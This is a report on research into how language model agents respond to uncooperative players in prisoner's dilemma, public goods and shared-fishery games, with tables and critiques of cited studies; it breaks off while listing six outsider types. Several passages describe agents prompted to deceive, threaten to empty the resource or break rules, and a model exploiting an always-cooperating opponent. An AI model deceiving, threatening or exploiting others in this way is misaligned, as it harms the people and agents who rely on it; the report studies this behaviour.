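# How language model agents treat parties that will not cooperate in shared-resource games

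## Shared-resource games and the possible replies to a party that will not cooperate

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. When several agents draw on one resource or bargain over how to divide it, their interests only partly overlap, because each gains by taking more but all lose if everyone does. Economists and psychologists have studied people in this situation for decades, using small games with exact rules. Researchers now run the same games with language models as the players.

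A party that will not cooperate may take too much, break its word or refuse to deal. This report calls that party the outsider, and the other agents' agreements do not bind it. The experiments measure how those other agents, the insiders, react.

### How a language model plays

A model in these experiments interacts with the game only through text. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games, using minimal prompts. Each prompt lists the actions under neutral labels such as A0 and A1, gives the points each player earns for every combination of moves, and instructs the model to maximise its own total. The model replies with a percentage for each action, and a program draws the actual move from those percentages. When the game repeats, the next prompt also lists the moves of recent rounds. The researchers left out the games' familiar names so that a model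 would have to reason about the payoffs, but in one logged answer Gemini 3 Flash still recognised the prisoner's dilemma from the numbers alone.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a richer setting, a simulation named GovSim. The prompt gives the model a name, an occupation and dated notes of what has happened so far, and the model gets a turn to speak in a monthly group chat. After each chat, the software prompts the model to write down what it needs to remember and includes those notes in later prompts. An agent can carry a grudge from one month to the next only through these notes.

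The outsider may also be a language model, prompted to care only about profit, as in one of the GovSim experiments. It may instead be a different model that happens to be less cooperative, or a few lines of code that follow a fixed strategy such as "always defect". Talking to the outsider might change its behavior only if it is a language model.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

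The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Defection, in this game and the others, is the choice that benefits the chooser at the others' cost. Tewolde and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

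Whatever the other player does, the row player earns one more point by defecting, getting 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Game theorists call such a move dominant. The same holds for the column player, so two players who each follow their own interest end with 1 point apiece when they could have had 2. A player who already knows that the other side will defect only has to compare 0 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting. Cooperating would give the defector two more points and gain the player nothing.

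Talking first does not change this. Cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on the payoffs, leaves the dilemma as it was, so Tewolde and colleagues list it among the arrangements that cannot resolve a one-shot dilemma. The newer models in their test, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always defected when the game had one round. Only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. According to the theory, the newer models played correctly, so a low cooperation rate is not necessarily a fault.

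A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a pot. The pot is multiplied and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. CoopEval uses three players and a multiplier of 1.5, so each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player. The contributor loses half a unit, while the group as a whole gains half a unit. Each player ends with 1.5 units if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. If two players contribute and an outsider never does, the contributors end with 1 each and the outsider with 2. The two contributors would also have ended with 1 each if both had kept their units, and either could get 1.5 by being the only one of the two to stop contributing.

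### Repeated play and the last round

Players can respond to each other's earlier moves only if a game has more than one round. Two simple strategies for doing so appear throughout the literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. Both are forms of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating if and only if the other party has cooperated. Unlike grim trigger, tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after the other player does.

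According to LessWrong's *prisoners dilemma* page, variants of tit-for-tat have won almost every computer tournament of the repeated game. These results depend on which strategies enter. Against a party that always defects, tit-for-tat scores one point less than it could have in the first round, and after that it does as well as any strategy can.

Grim trigger shows most clearly how a threat can support cooperation. Suppose that after every round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, as in CoopEval, so that a game lasts five rounds on average. Against a grim trigger player, steady cooperation earns an average of 2 × 5 = 10 points. Defecting from the start earns an average of 7 points, with 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the four expected later rounds. With these payoffs, steady cooperation earns more whenever the chance of another round exceeds one half.

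The calculation holds only if the end of the game is uncertain. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither can respond to a defection in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. The post *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?* points out that the argument requires only a finite upper limit on the number of rounds, not an exact number. People do not reliably play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa, who ran informal experiments with the game by 1951, found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects followed the backward argument.

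Cooperation is possible when players do not know when the game will end, but it is not guaranteed. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any outcome, including bad ones. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* therefore does not treat random end dates or infinite repetition as a satisfactory solution.

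Experimenters who want to leave room for cooperation therefore don't tell the models when the game will end. CoopEval stops after fifteen rounds and weights each round's points by the chance of reaching that round, but its prompt mentions only the 80 per cent chance of another round. GovSim stops after twelve months, but its prompt refers only to "many months".

### The fishery

A common-pool resource is a stock that anyone in the group can draw on. It regrows, but it collapses if the users take too much. Each round starts with what the previous round left, which is not true of either game above.

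GovSim's first version simulates a lake with five fishers. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and starts full. Each month every fisher privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the software removes all five catches at once. If the requests add up to more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish one ton at a time, each to a randomly chosen fisher whose request has not yet been met. It then announces each fisher's catch, and the five talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the cap of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all twelve months. Two sister versions, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute, use the same mathematics.

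The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch after which the stock regrows to its present level. With h(t) for the stock in month t and g for the monthly regrowth, Piatti and colleagues define it as

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}.

Because the remaining fish double, a total catch of x tons from a stock of h tons is sustainable if 2(h − x) ≥ h. The threshold is therefore half the stock, which is 50 tons when the lake is full and 30 tons when it holds 60. Five fishers who share a full lake equally can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons a year.

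Now suppose one of the five is an outsider who takes 30 tons every month. In the first case, the four insiders keep taking 10 tons each. The five take 70 tons in total, so 30 remain, and the lake starts month two with 60. They ask for 70 again, which empties the lake. Each insider ends with at most 20 tons and the outsider with at least 50.

Suppose instead that the insiders take 5 tons each. Their 20 tons and the outsider's 30 add up to 50, so the lake returns to 100 every month. After a year each insider has 60 tons and the outsider has 360. This is compensation, in which insiders take less than their fair share to offset what the outsider takes. If everyone copies the outsider and asks for 30 tons, the requests come to 150, the lake is empty in month one, and each fisher ends with about 20 tons.

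When the insiders compensate by taking less, the outsider gets six times what an insider gets. But each insider still gets at least three times what it would have got by insisting on its fair share or retaliating in kind. Giving way to a defector never benefits a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It can in the fishery, because the fish that an insider leaves in the water double in number and the insider can catch some of them later.

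Much of this fails because the insiders learn about the outsider too late. Catches become public only after the harvest, so if the insiders start at 10 tons each, the lake has regrown only to 60 tons by the time they find out. The threshold is then 30, and the outsider takes all of it. If the insiders stop fishing altogether, the stock stays at 60, and if they catch even one ton, it shrinks. Insiders who were not cautious from the first month therefore cannot refill the lake unless the outsider also cuts its catch. An outsider taking 20 tons would be a much milder problem. The stock would be 80 after the first month, and the lake would refill after one month without fishing by the insiders.

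Insiders may also be tempted to stop cooperating with each other. If everyone else asks for 10 tons, a fisher who suddenly asks for all 100 gets about 60, since random rationing almost always meets the small requests in full. That equals six months of a fair share, but it leaves no fish for later. If an outsider asks for 30 tons and the other insiders ask for 5 each, the same request yields about 55 tons, or eleven months of the reduced share. An insider who expects the fishery to last a full year should therefore still hold back, though by a small margin, and one who expects it to end after ten months should not. The outsider's greed roughly doubles how long insiders must expect the fishery to last for cooperation to be worthwhile.

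Restraint may also encourage the outsider to take more. If the insiders cut their own catch to offset any overshoot, the outsider can raise its catch from 30 tons to 40 and leave the lake just as healthy, with 10 tons for the four insiders to divide. Nothing in the rules stops the outsider from taking more until the insiders are left with nothing. The only deterrent is the risk that one of the insiders gives up and empties the lake.

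"Cooperative" therefore needs a separate definition for each game. It describes a move in the prisoner's dilemma and a contribution in the public goods game. In the fishery, a catch of 10 tons is an equal share and a catch of 5 compensates for someone else's larger catch, but whether either one preserves the lake depends on how much everybody else takes. The usual measures can also give conflicting results. Besides survival, Piatti and colleagues report efficiency, which is the total catch as a share of the 600 tons that the lake can sustainably yield in a year, and equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. In the year when the insiders each catch 5 tons a month, survival and efficiency are at their maximum, and only equality, at 60 per cent, reflects the fact that one fisher took most of the fish.

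### What the insiders can do

The replies open to an insider fall under six headings, though not every game allows all of them.

- Compensate: take less, or pay in more, to make up for the outsider. This makes sense where a total has to stay within a limit. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma there is no total to protect.
- Ignore: carry on as before, like the insiders who stay at 10 tons.
- Match: do what the outsider does. Tit-for-tat is a rule for matching. Between two players the response lands on the offender, whereas a fisher who matches a greedy catch harms the whole lake, other insiders included.
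- Persuade: use talk to bring the outsider round. The GovSim prompt tells the fishers outright that they can use the monthly chat to "negotiate and persuade others".
- Punish: impose a sanction, a penalty on one particular player, usually at some cost to the punisher. The basic fishery has no such move. Piatti and colleagues did include "punishment" among the categories into which they sorted the agents' remarks, but a fisher who announces a penalty there has no means of collecting it.
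- Exclude: refuse to deal with the outsider, or shut it out of the resource. This takes a rule that lets players leave or expel, and the lake has none. Other designs supply formal penalties or enforceable contracts.

Catch figures alone often don't show which of these replies an agent is making. Piatti and colleagues noticed that some models, including GPT-4-turbo, argued for limits below the sustainable share even in ordinary groups, where there was no greedy member to compensate for. Only a comparison run without the outsider can show whether a 5-ton catch from such a model is compensation or habit. High catches are also ambiguous. An insider that jumps to 30 tons after the outsider does may be retaliating, may have concluded that the lake is lost and that it should take what is left, or may simply be copying the outsider.

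## Two-player games against opponents that defect

The simplest way to see how a model treats an outsider is to give it one opponent whose moves the experimenter controls. When the opponent defects, the model can defect too, keep cooperating, or retaliate for a while and then cooperate again. It usually has no other options, because the players can't talk, fine each other or leave.

### Early results

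Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, paired GPT-4 with an agent that defects once and then always cooperates. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even when told in the prompt that the other agent would defect only once. This matches the strategy known as grim trigger. Akata and colleagues point out that it isn't necessarily a mistake. Defecting in every round earns the most if a player knows how many rounds there are and that the other side will cooperate whatever happens. But there is a reason to overlook one defection if the player knows that the other side sometimes errs.

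In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 faced opponents that defected at random, at different rates. The models tended not to defect first, but they favoured cooperation only when the opponent's defection rate was low. Fontana and colleagues judged them at least as cooperative as a typical human player. Llama 3 behaved more like people than the other two did, and it exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. An opponent that moves at random cannot learn from retaliation, so defecting in every round scores highest, and any cooperation helps the opponent at the model's expense.

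Some of this early conduct may have come from recognising a famous game. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o always opened the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma by cooperating. After the researchers flipped the payoff matrix, it still opened with cooperation in 65 per cent of games when it had to reason first, and in 30 per cent when it did not. In its reasoning, it identified the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, although the prompt had not named it. It also assumed that a lone defector goes free, which is true in the textbook version but was not true here. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, opened with cooperation in at least 85 per cent of the flipped games and named tit-for-tat as a strategy that tends to work well. A model's response to a defector may therefore partly reflect advice it has read about this game.

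### Reactions round by round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measures how 25 models from seven developers react to defection. The opponents in the prisoner's dilemma include thirteen fixed strategies, among them always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that moves at random. Each prompt gives the rules, the number of rounds (usually ten) and every earlier move, and labels the two options with neutral letters such as J and F. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

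Affonso then computed, across all pairs of consecutive rounds, how often the model cooperated after the opponent had cooperated and how often it cooperated after the opponent had defected (the forgiveness rate). The table gives both rates for eleven of the models, in per cent.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Rounds that followed a defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
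| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 179 | strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 227 | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 1,875 | grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 181 | grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 195 | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 1,726 | moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 248 | strict reciprocator |
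| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 1,208 | moderate reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 1,957 | anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 | 2,531 | unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2,359 | unconditional defector |

Most models retaliate when an opponent defects, and 20 of the 25 cooperated in fewer than one in ten of the rounds that followed a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model overall, but it rarely did so after a defection. Affonso's opening figure shows it cooperating with an opponent that has just defected, on the ground that cooperation benefits both sides in the long run, but the model cooperated in only about 8 of 179 such rounds. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano both nearly always defect after an opponent defects, and they differ in how they respond to cooperation.

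### How far the labels hold

Affonso calls a model a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 per cent after defection. A grudge-holder meets the same first condition but forgives less than 3 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 forgives 1.5 per cent of the time and meets both conditions for a grudge-holder, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

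Some of the data are also too limited to separate the two labels reliably. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played each opponent only once in each game. Gemini 3 Pro is labelled a grudge-holder because it forgave about 5 of 181 defections, while Opus 4.6, which forgave about 8 of 179, is not. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly 1 to 6 per cent and 2 to 9 per cent, overlap for most of their length, and they would be wider if they allowed for rounds of the same game not being independent. The grudge-holder label is much safer for Gemini 3 Flash, which forgave about 6 of 1,875 defections.

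A larger problem is that the forgiveness rate cannot distinguish the two strategies the labels are meant to describe. Affonso compares strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger. But both strategies defect right after the opponent defects, so a perfect player of either would have a forgiveness rate of zero. Only tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the opponent does, and this affects the rate of cooperation after the opponent cooperates.

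Gemini 3 Pro's 77.5 per cent cooperation rate after an opponent's cooperation might then be partly a trace of grim trigger, but the last round accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the tenth and last round, which is one of only nine rounds that follow another. Even if it had answered every earlier cooperative move in kind, its rate would have been about 89 per cent.

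The rates also pool all opponents and ten different games, including public goods games and a commons dilemma, even though the same forgiving move can help a player against one opponent and hurt it against another. Suspicious tit-for-tat, one of the thirteen fixed strategies, defects in round one and then copies the other player's previous move. If a strict tit-for-tat player meets it, the two take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round each. If the player overlooks the first defection, both cooperate from round two onwards and earn 3 points a round each. Against an opponent that always defects, overlooking a defection just loses the player a point. Opus 4.6's eight forgiving rounds could therefore be sensible attempts at cooperation or mistakes, and the pooled rate doesn't distinguish between them.

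Affonso suggests that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 per cent keep a pair from getting stuck in mutual defection for good, but ten rounds leave little time for this to happen. Suppose that a model and a tit-for-tat opponent are already defecting against each other in round one, and that in each later round the model has a 4.5 per cent chance of cooperating anyway. The chance that it cooperates at least once by round ten is 34 per cent. At Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 2.8 per cent, the chance is 23 per cent, so the supposed grudge-holder and the supposed reciprocator would both usually still be defecting when the game ends.

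Forgiving too much carries a different risk, that of being exploited. In one game from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played against an opponent that always cooperated. After each sentence of the model's reasoning in round 14, the researchers estimated how likely the model thought it was that its opponent was an unconditional cooperator, and how likely the model was to defect. The estimated probability of defection rose sharply once the model had correctly concluded that its opponent always cooperated.

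The label "unconditional defector" fits GPT-5 Nano well, since its cooperation rates after cooperation and after defection differ by about one percentage point. It fits GPT-5 Mini less well, because that model seldom cooperated but did so nearly four times as often after cooperation as after defection.

Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.2 per cent of the time) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3 per cent). An opponent could exploit such a player by defecting more. Each figure is based on more than a thousand rounds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could result from pooling the games. If Llama cooperated more in games where its opponents defected more, the combined figures could show a reversal that occurs in no single game. The model may also have lost track of which option was which. In one passage,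 Affonso says the letter that stands for cooperation could change from round to round, which would make the history hard for a weaker model to follow.

Comparisons between small and large models also need some care, because the 16 mostly cheaper models played each other as well as the fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies. A Claude Haiku and a Claude Opus in this dataset therefore faced different sets of opponents.

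### A forced betrayal and an offer of peace

To learn whether a model will return to cooperation, an experimenter has to stage a defection and then have the opponent back down. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, did this with Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game. In such a game, rival firms each decide how much to produce, and a larger total lowers what everybody earns per unit. If the two firms produce x₁ and x₂, the first one earns

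π₁ = x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂).

When both firms produce 5, neither can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns 25. When both limit output to 3.75, each earns 28.1. A firm that breaks this arrangement does best by producing 5.625, which earns it 31.6 and leaves the other with 21.1. These payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma, except that firms can choose how much to defect.

Both agents started with an output of 5 and gradually lowered it to 3.75 by round five, without any messages. In round six the software raised the opponent's output to 5.625, and the agent responded with 5. In round seven the software cut the opponent's output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75.

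The agent's first response was mostly self-interest, though Yao and colleagues read it as punishment. Against an output of 5.625, staying at 3.75 would have earned the agent 21.1. The most profitable response, about 4.7, would have earned 22.0, and its choice of 5 earned 21.9. It therefore gave up a tenth of a point to hurt the other side more than its own interest required. The defector's profit still fell from 31.6 to 24.6, so a real opponent would have learned that the betrayal was not worthwhile. Since both agents had started at 5, the agent may also have simply returned to its output from before cooperation began.

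The return to 3.75 involved a larger sacrifice. With the opponent at 2.5, the agent earned 32.8 when it could have earned 39.1 by producing 6.25. GPT-4 made no such return in 2023. But the two tests differ in an important way, because the opponent here did more than resume its old conduct. It made up for its betrayal by cutting its output well below the cooperative level. This leaves open whether the agent would have forgiven an opponent that merely went back to 3.75.

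The main doubt about this result concerns the prompt, because Yao and colleagues do not state which of their prompts they used. Their cooperative prompt for a related game explains the benefits of cooperation and instructs the agent to match a cooperative opponent and, if others exploit it, to "punish them by bidding high in the next round." An agent that retaliates after receiving this prompt is following an instruction. The paper also shows only one sequence of moves, which demonstrates that a model can retaliate and then relent, but not how often this happens.

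### Strategies written in advance

In all the experiments described so far, the model makes a new decision in every round. In another design, the model writes a complete strategy in ordinary language before play begins, and the strategy is then turned into a short program through a second request. The programs then play each other. This lets people read a strategy before anyone uses it. It also avoids a known weakness of models that choose move by move, which sometimes fail to notice even that an opponent is copying them.

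Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck introduced this design for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2025, with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied it to four newer models. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 strategies with an aggressive attitude, 25 with a cooperative one and 25 with a neutral one. Every strategy then played every other for 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs as in Affonso's standard game. The table gives the share of rounds in which strategies cooperated when the prompt openly described the task in game-theory terms.

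| Model | Cooperative strategies, against aggressive ones | Aggressive strategies, against cooperative ones | Aggressive strategies, against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.298 | 0.297 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.088 | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.413 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The second column shows that, in every row, the cooperative strategies cooperated almost exactly as often as their opponents did. The figures in the first column therefore mainly reflect how aggressive the "aggressive" strategies were, and don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro writes patient strategies and GPT-5.4 Mini vindictive ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies were so mild that they cooperated with each other 41 per cent of the time.

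The remaining difference, 0.001 in each row, amounts to one round in a match of 1,000. Tit-for-tat would produce exactly this difference, since it copies its opponent on every move after the first. The scores are also consistent with tit-for-tat. An aggressive strategy outscored its cooperative opponent by at most 0.005 points a round, or 5 points over a match, which is the lead a player gains by exploiting its opponent once. But aggressive strategies earned only 1.1 to 2.4 points a round against cooperative strategies, which earned 3 among themselves.

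The matching became much less exact when the prompt hid the game. In that version the model wrote its strategy for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and only afterwards translated it into moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies then averaged 1.80 points a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 0.99, less than the 1 point a player can guarantee by always defecting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies also scored less than its aggressive ones, 1.51 against 1.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's two types scored about the same. At least for some models, then, the quick retaliation in the table above depends on recognising the prisoner's dilemma, a cue that would be missing in a contract dispute or a shared water supply.

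Zúñiga Bolívar also tested which attitude spreads when agents copy one another. In a population of twelve, agents were more likely to copy those with higher scores, and this continued until all twelve had the same attitude. If the population started with four agents of each of the three attitudes, aggression would take over in a third of runs by chance. With the openly game-theoretic prompt, it took over in 2 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older models ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced similar results, at 14 and 4 per cent. Even when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in only 12 to 36 per cent of runs with the newer models.

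Much of this disappeared when the software introduced errors by reversing each move with a probability of 10 per cent. Aggression then won 14 to 31 per cent of the runs that began with equal numbers, and 52 to 63 per cent of those that began with an aggressive majority. Strategies like tit-for-tat cannot distinguish accidental defection from deliberate defection, so one error can lead two cooperative players to retaliate against each other.

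These results describe a single set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Each model also wrote the code for its strategies, so any programming mistakes count as part of its measured behavior.

### Populations of hundreds

Retaliation protects cooperation well in two-player matches. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested model-written strategies in larger groups, where retaliation mostly failed to protect cooperation. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three games, using several synonyms for "selfish" and "collective" in the prompts.

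The three games were public goods, common-pool resource and "collective risk", in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. Players chose between two options in each of the 20 rounds and could not communicate. After each round they learned how many others had cooperated, but not which ones.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant running on one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, the users played in random groups. Each user then compared results with another random user, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. A few users changed theirs at random. After 2,000 generations, the populations had settled as follows. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled from 0 per cent (the worst possible outcome) to 100 per cent (the best).

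| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to the chance that a group will consist entirely of collective users. If half of all users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four will be like this, and their members will do so well that others copy them. In groups of 64 this almost never happens. Selfish users in mixed groups earn more than the collective users alongside them, so selfishness spreads in these larger groups even though it makes the whole population poorer.

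In the public goods game, the return on contributing fell as groups grew. The multiplier stayed at 2, so a player gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Part of the collapse must come from this stronger incentive to withhold contributions rather than from group size itself. The model also assumes that users care only about payoffs and switch assistants freely, and Willis and colleagues present the results as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

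### Where retaliation lands

Two-player experiments also cannot show how retaliation harms bystanders, because they have no bystanders. An example is the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2, in which one player is an outsider who never contributes. When the three insiders each put in a unit, they end the round with 1.5 each and the outsider ends with 2.5. If one insider stops contributing in protest, the outsider drops to 2, but the protester profits, rising from 1.5 to 2. The two bystanders, who still contribute, each drop from 1.5 to 1, losing as much as the outsider does.

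Anyone who sees only the number of contributors also cannot tell the protester from a second outsider. Yao and colleagues found a related problem when they moved from pairs to larger groups. Their agents cooperated when they could see what each of the others did, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total was all they needed to work out their payoffs.

A rule for a group must therefore specify how many defectors to tolerate, which tit-for-tat does not need to do. Willis and colleagues print one typical collective strategy per model for the public goods game, and the code shows how each would respond to a lone defector in a group of four. Claude Haiku 4.5's strategy always cooperates if at least half of the others cooperated in the previous round, and cooperates with decreasing probability below that threshold. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperates as long as at least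 half of the whole group did. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's requires two cooperators among the other three. If there are fewer, it defects, then tries cooperating again with a probability of one half each round.

If all three insiders used the same one of these programs, each would see two others contributing, and all three would keep contributing for twenty rounds while the outsider collected 2.5 points in each. With two outsiders, GPT-5.4 Mini's program would keep contributing, Claude's would contribute 70 per cent of the time after a round in which both insiders did, and Gemini's would start to defect. Each program is a single example from near the middle of a large and varied set. As a whole, Gemini's collective strategies came closest to a stricter rule, under which a player contributes only if all three others did so in the previous round. Under that rule, a single outsider would end all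 contributions in round two.

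## One greedy agent placed in a group that shares a resource

Members of a group that shares a fishery can respond to an outsider in more ways than a player with only two options. They can catch a few tons less, and in most versions of the game they can talk to the outsider. But the outsider can destroy the resource before they have time to respond, and this happened often in the experiments.

### The GovSim newcomer

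In 2024, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage a GovSim resource for three months, which gave them time to settle on a norm. A fifth GPT-4o agent then joined without having seen this history. Its prompt described a newcomer who wants to expand a fishing business, does not care whether the lake has fish in the future, and is willing to "take risks and break the rules". Unlike the ordinary GovSim prompt, the prompt for the other four described each of them as a local who cares about the village and its people.

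The researchers ran this experiment five times in each of GovSim's three scenarios. The table compares the results with those of ordinary GPT-4o groups. An equality score of 100 means everyone gained the same amount.

| Scenario | Surviving runs, without and with newcomer | Average months survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5, 5 of 5 | 12.0, 12.0 | 98.0, 85.8 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5, 0 of 5 | 6.6, 4.4 | 94.7, 86.7 |
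| River | 2 of 5, 0 of 5 | 9.2, 3.4 | 90.5, 42.7 |
| All three | 8 of 15, 5 of 15 | 9.3, 6.6 | 94.4, 71.7 |

With the greedy newcomer in the group, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the average gain per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8 units. The drop in survival was from eight of fifteen runs to five of fifteen. If the newcomer had no effect, a difference in survival at least this large would still occur by chance about 46 per cent of the time.

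### When the resource collapsed

The month in which each failed run ended can be worked out from the averages and standard deviations in the paper's appendix. In the river game, one run seems to have ended in month two and another in month three, before the newcomer arrived. The other three ended in month four, the newcomer's first. In the pasture game, three ended in month four and two in month five.

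Agents learn what the others took only after the harvest, so nobody could have reacted to the newcomer before a collapse in month four. The insiders got to talk to the newcomer and then harvest again in only two of the ten failed runs. The other eight provide no evidence of how GPT-4o responds to greed.

In the three river runs it joined, the newcomer apparently used up most of the clean water at once. The equality score of 42.7 is consistent with the newcomer taking about 77 of the 100 units in its first month, if the other four agents took equal amounts.

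The pasture was probably already running low before the newcomer joined. The five shepherds' recorded gains add up to only 58 hectares of grass on average, but a group has to graze at least 95 to exhaust a full pasture. The recorded gains must therefore leave out the months before the newcomer joined, and the pasture must have been well short of full by then. The fall in gain from 66.0 to 34.8 also overstates the damage, because it compares at most nine months with twelve.

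All five fishery runs survived, but the insiders may not have adapted there either, since their usual low catches could have been enough to save the lake. Ordinary GPT-4o groups caught 71.4 tons per fisher over the year, or about 6 tons a month, well below the sustainable 10. Four insiders fishing at that rate take 24 tons a month from a full lake, so a newcomer can take 26 tons every month without shrinking the stock. Groups with a newcomer caught more per fisher, 81.0 tons. The appendix compares this with a baseline of 108.8, but that figure is for GPT-4-turbo.

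The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the newcomer's greed from the effect of adding a fifth fisher. Four fishers can sustainably take 12.5 tons each, but if they do, even a newcomer who takes only 10 raises the total to 60 and shrinks the fish stock. A comparison with a well-meaning newcomer would show how much of the harm comes from having one more fisher.

### Talking the newcomer down

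Piatti and colleagues plot one run in which the newcomer took a large catch in month four and smaller ones afterwards. They attribute the change to its discussions with the other four agents.

An excerpt in the appendix shows one such discussion, though its caption gives the model as GPT-4, not GPT-4o. The five fishers have just caught 80 tons, and the newcomer, Luke, took 40 of those tons. John, a local, says he is concerned about the effect on the lake, mentions Luke's catch and asks him to consider changing strategy. Luke admits he had been "more aggressive" to get immediate returns and suggests a meeting to work out a sustainable plan.

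At this point, the insiders could have kept the lake from being emptied only by persuading Luke to catch less. The remaining 20 tons would double to 40, and another catch of 40 by Luke would take all of it even if nobody else fished.

But Luke also had a selfish reason to agree. If Luke had asked for 40 tons again and the others for 10 each, the software would have divided the remaining 40 tons at random, and Luke would have got about 8 before fishing ended for good. By taking less for a month or two, Luke could have had about 10 tons a month for most of the year. So the exchange doesn't show whether talking can persuade a newcomer who profits from continuing to take too much. Piatti and colleagues also don't report how often the newcomer agreed to take less, or test a newcomer that can't be persuaded, such as a program with a fixed catch.

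### Six ways of being uncooperative

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested more kinds of outsider and more models. They used GovSim with four agents and made one of them uncooperative from the start, in one of six ways:

- Greedy exploitation: it takes as much as it can.
- Strategic deception: it makes promises that it does not intend to keep.
- Threat: it takes a large share and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects.
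- Punishment: it cooperates until somebody exceeds a limit, then takes a large amount every month.
- First-mover advantage: it takes a lot early, which leaves the others with worse options.
- Panic buying: it takes a lot because it fears that the others will.

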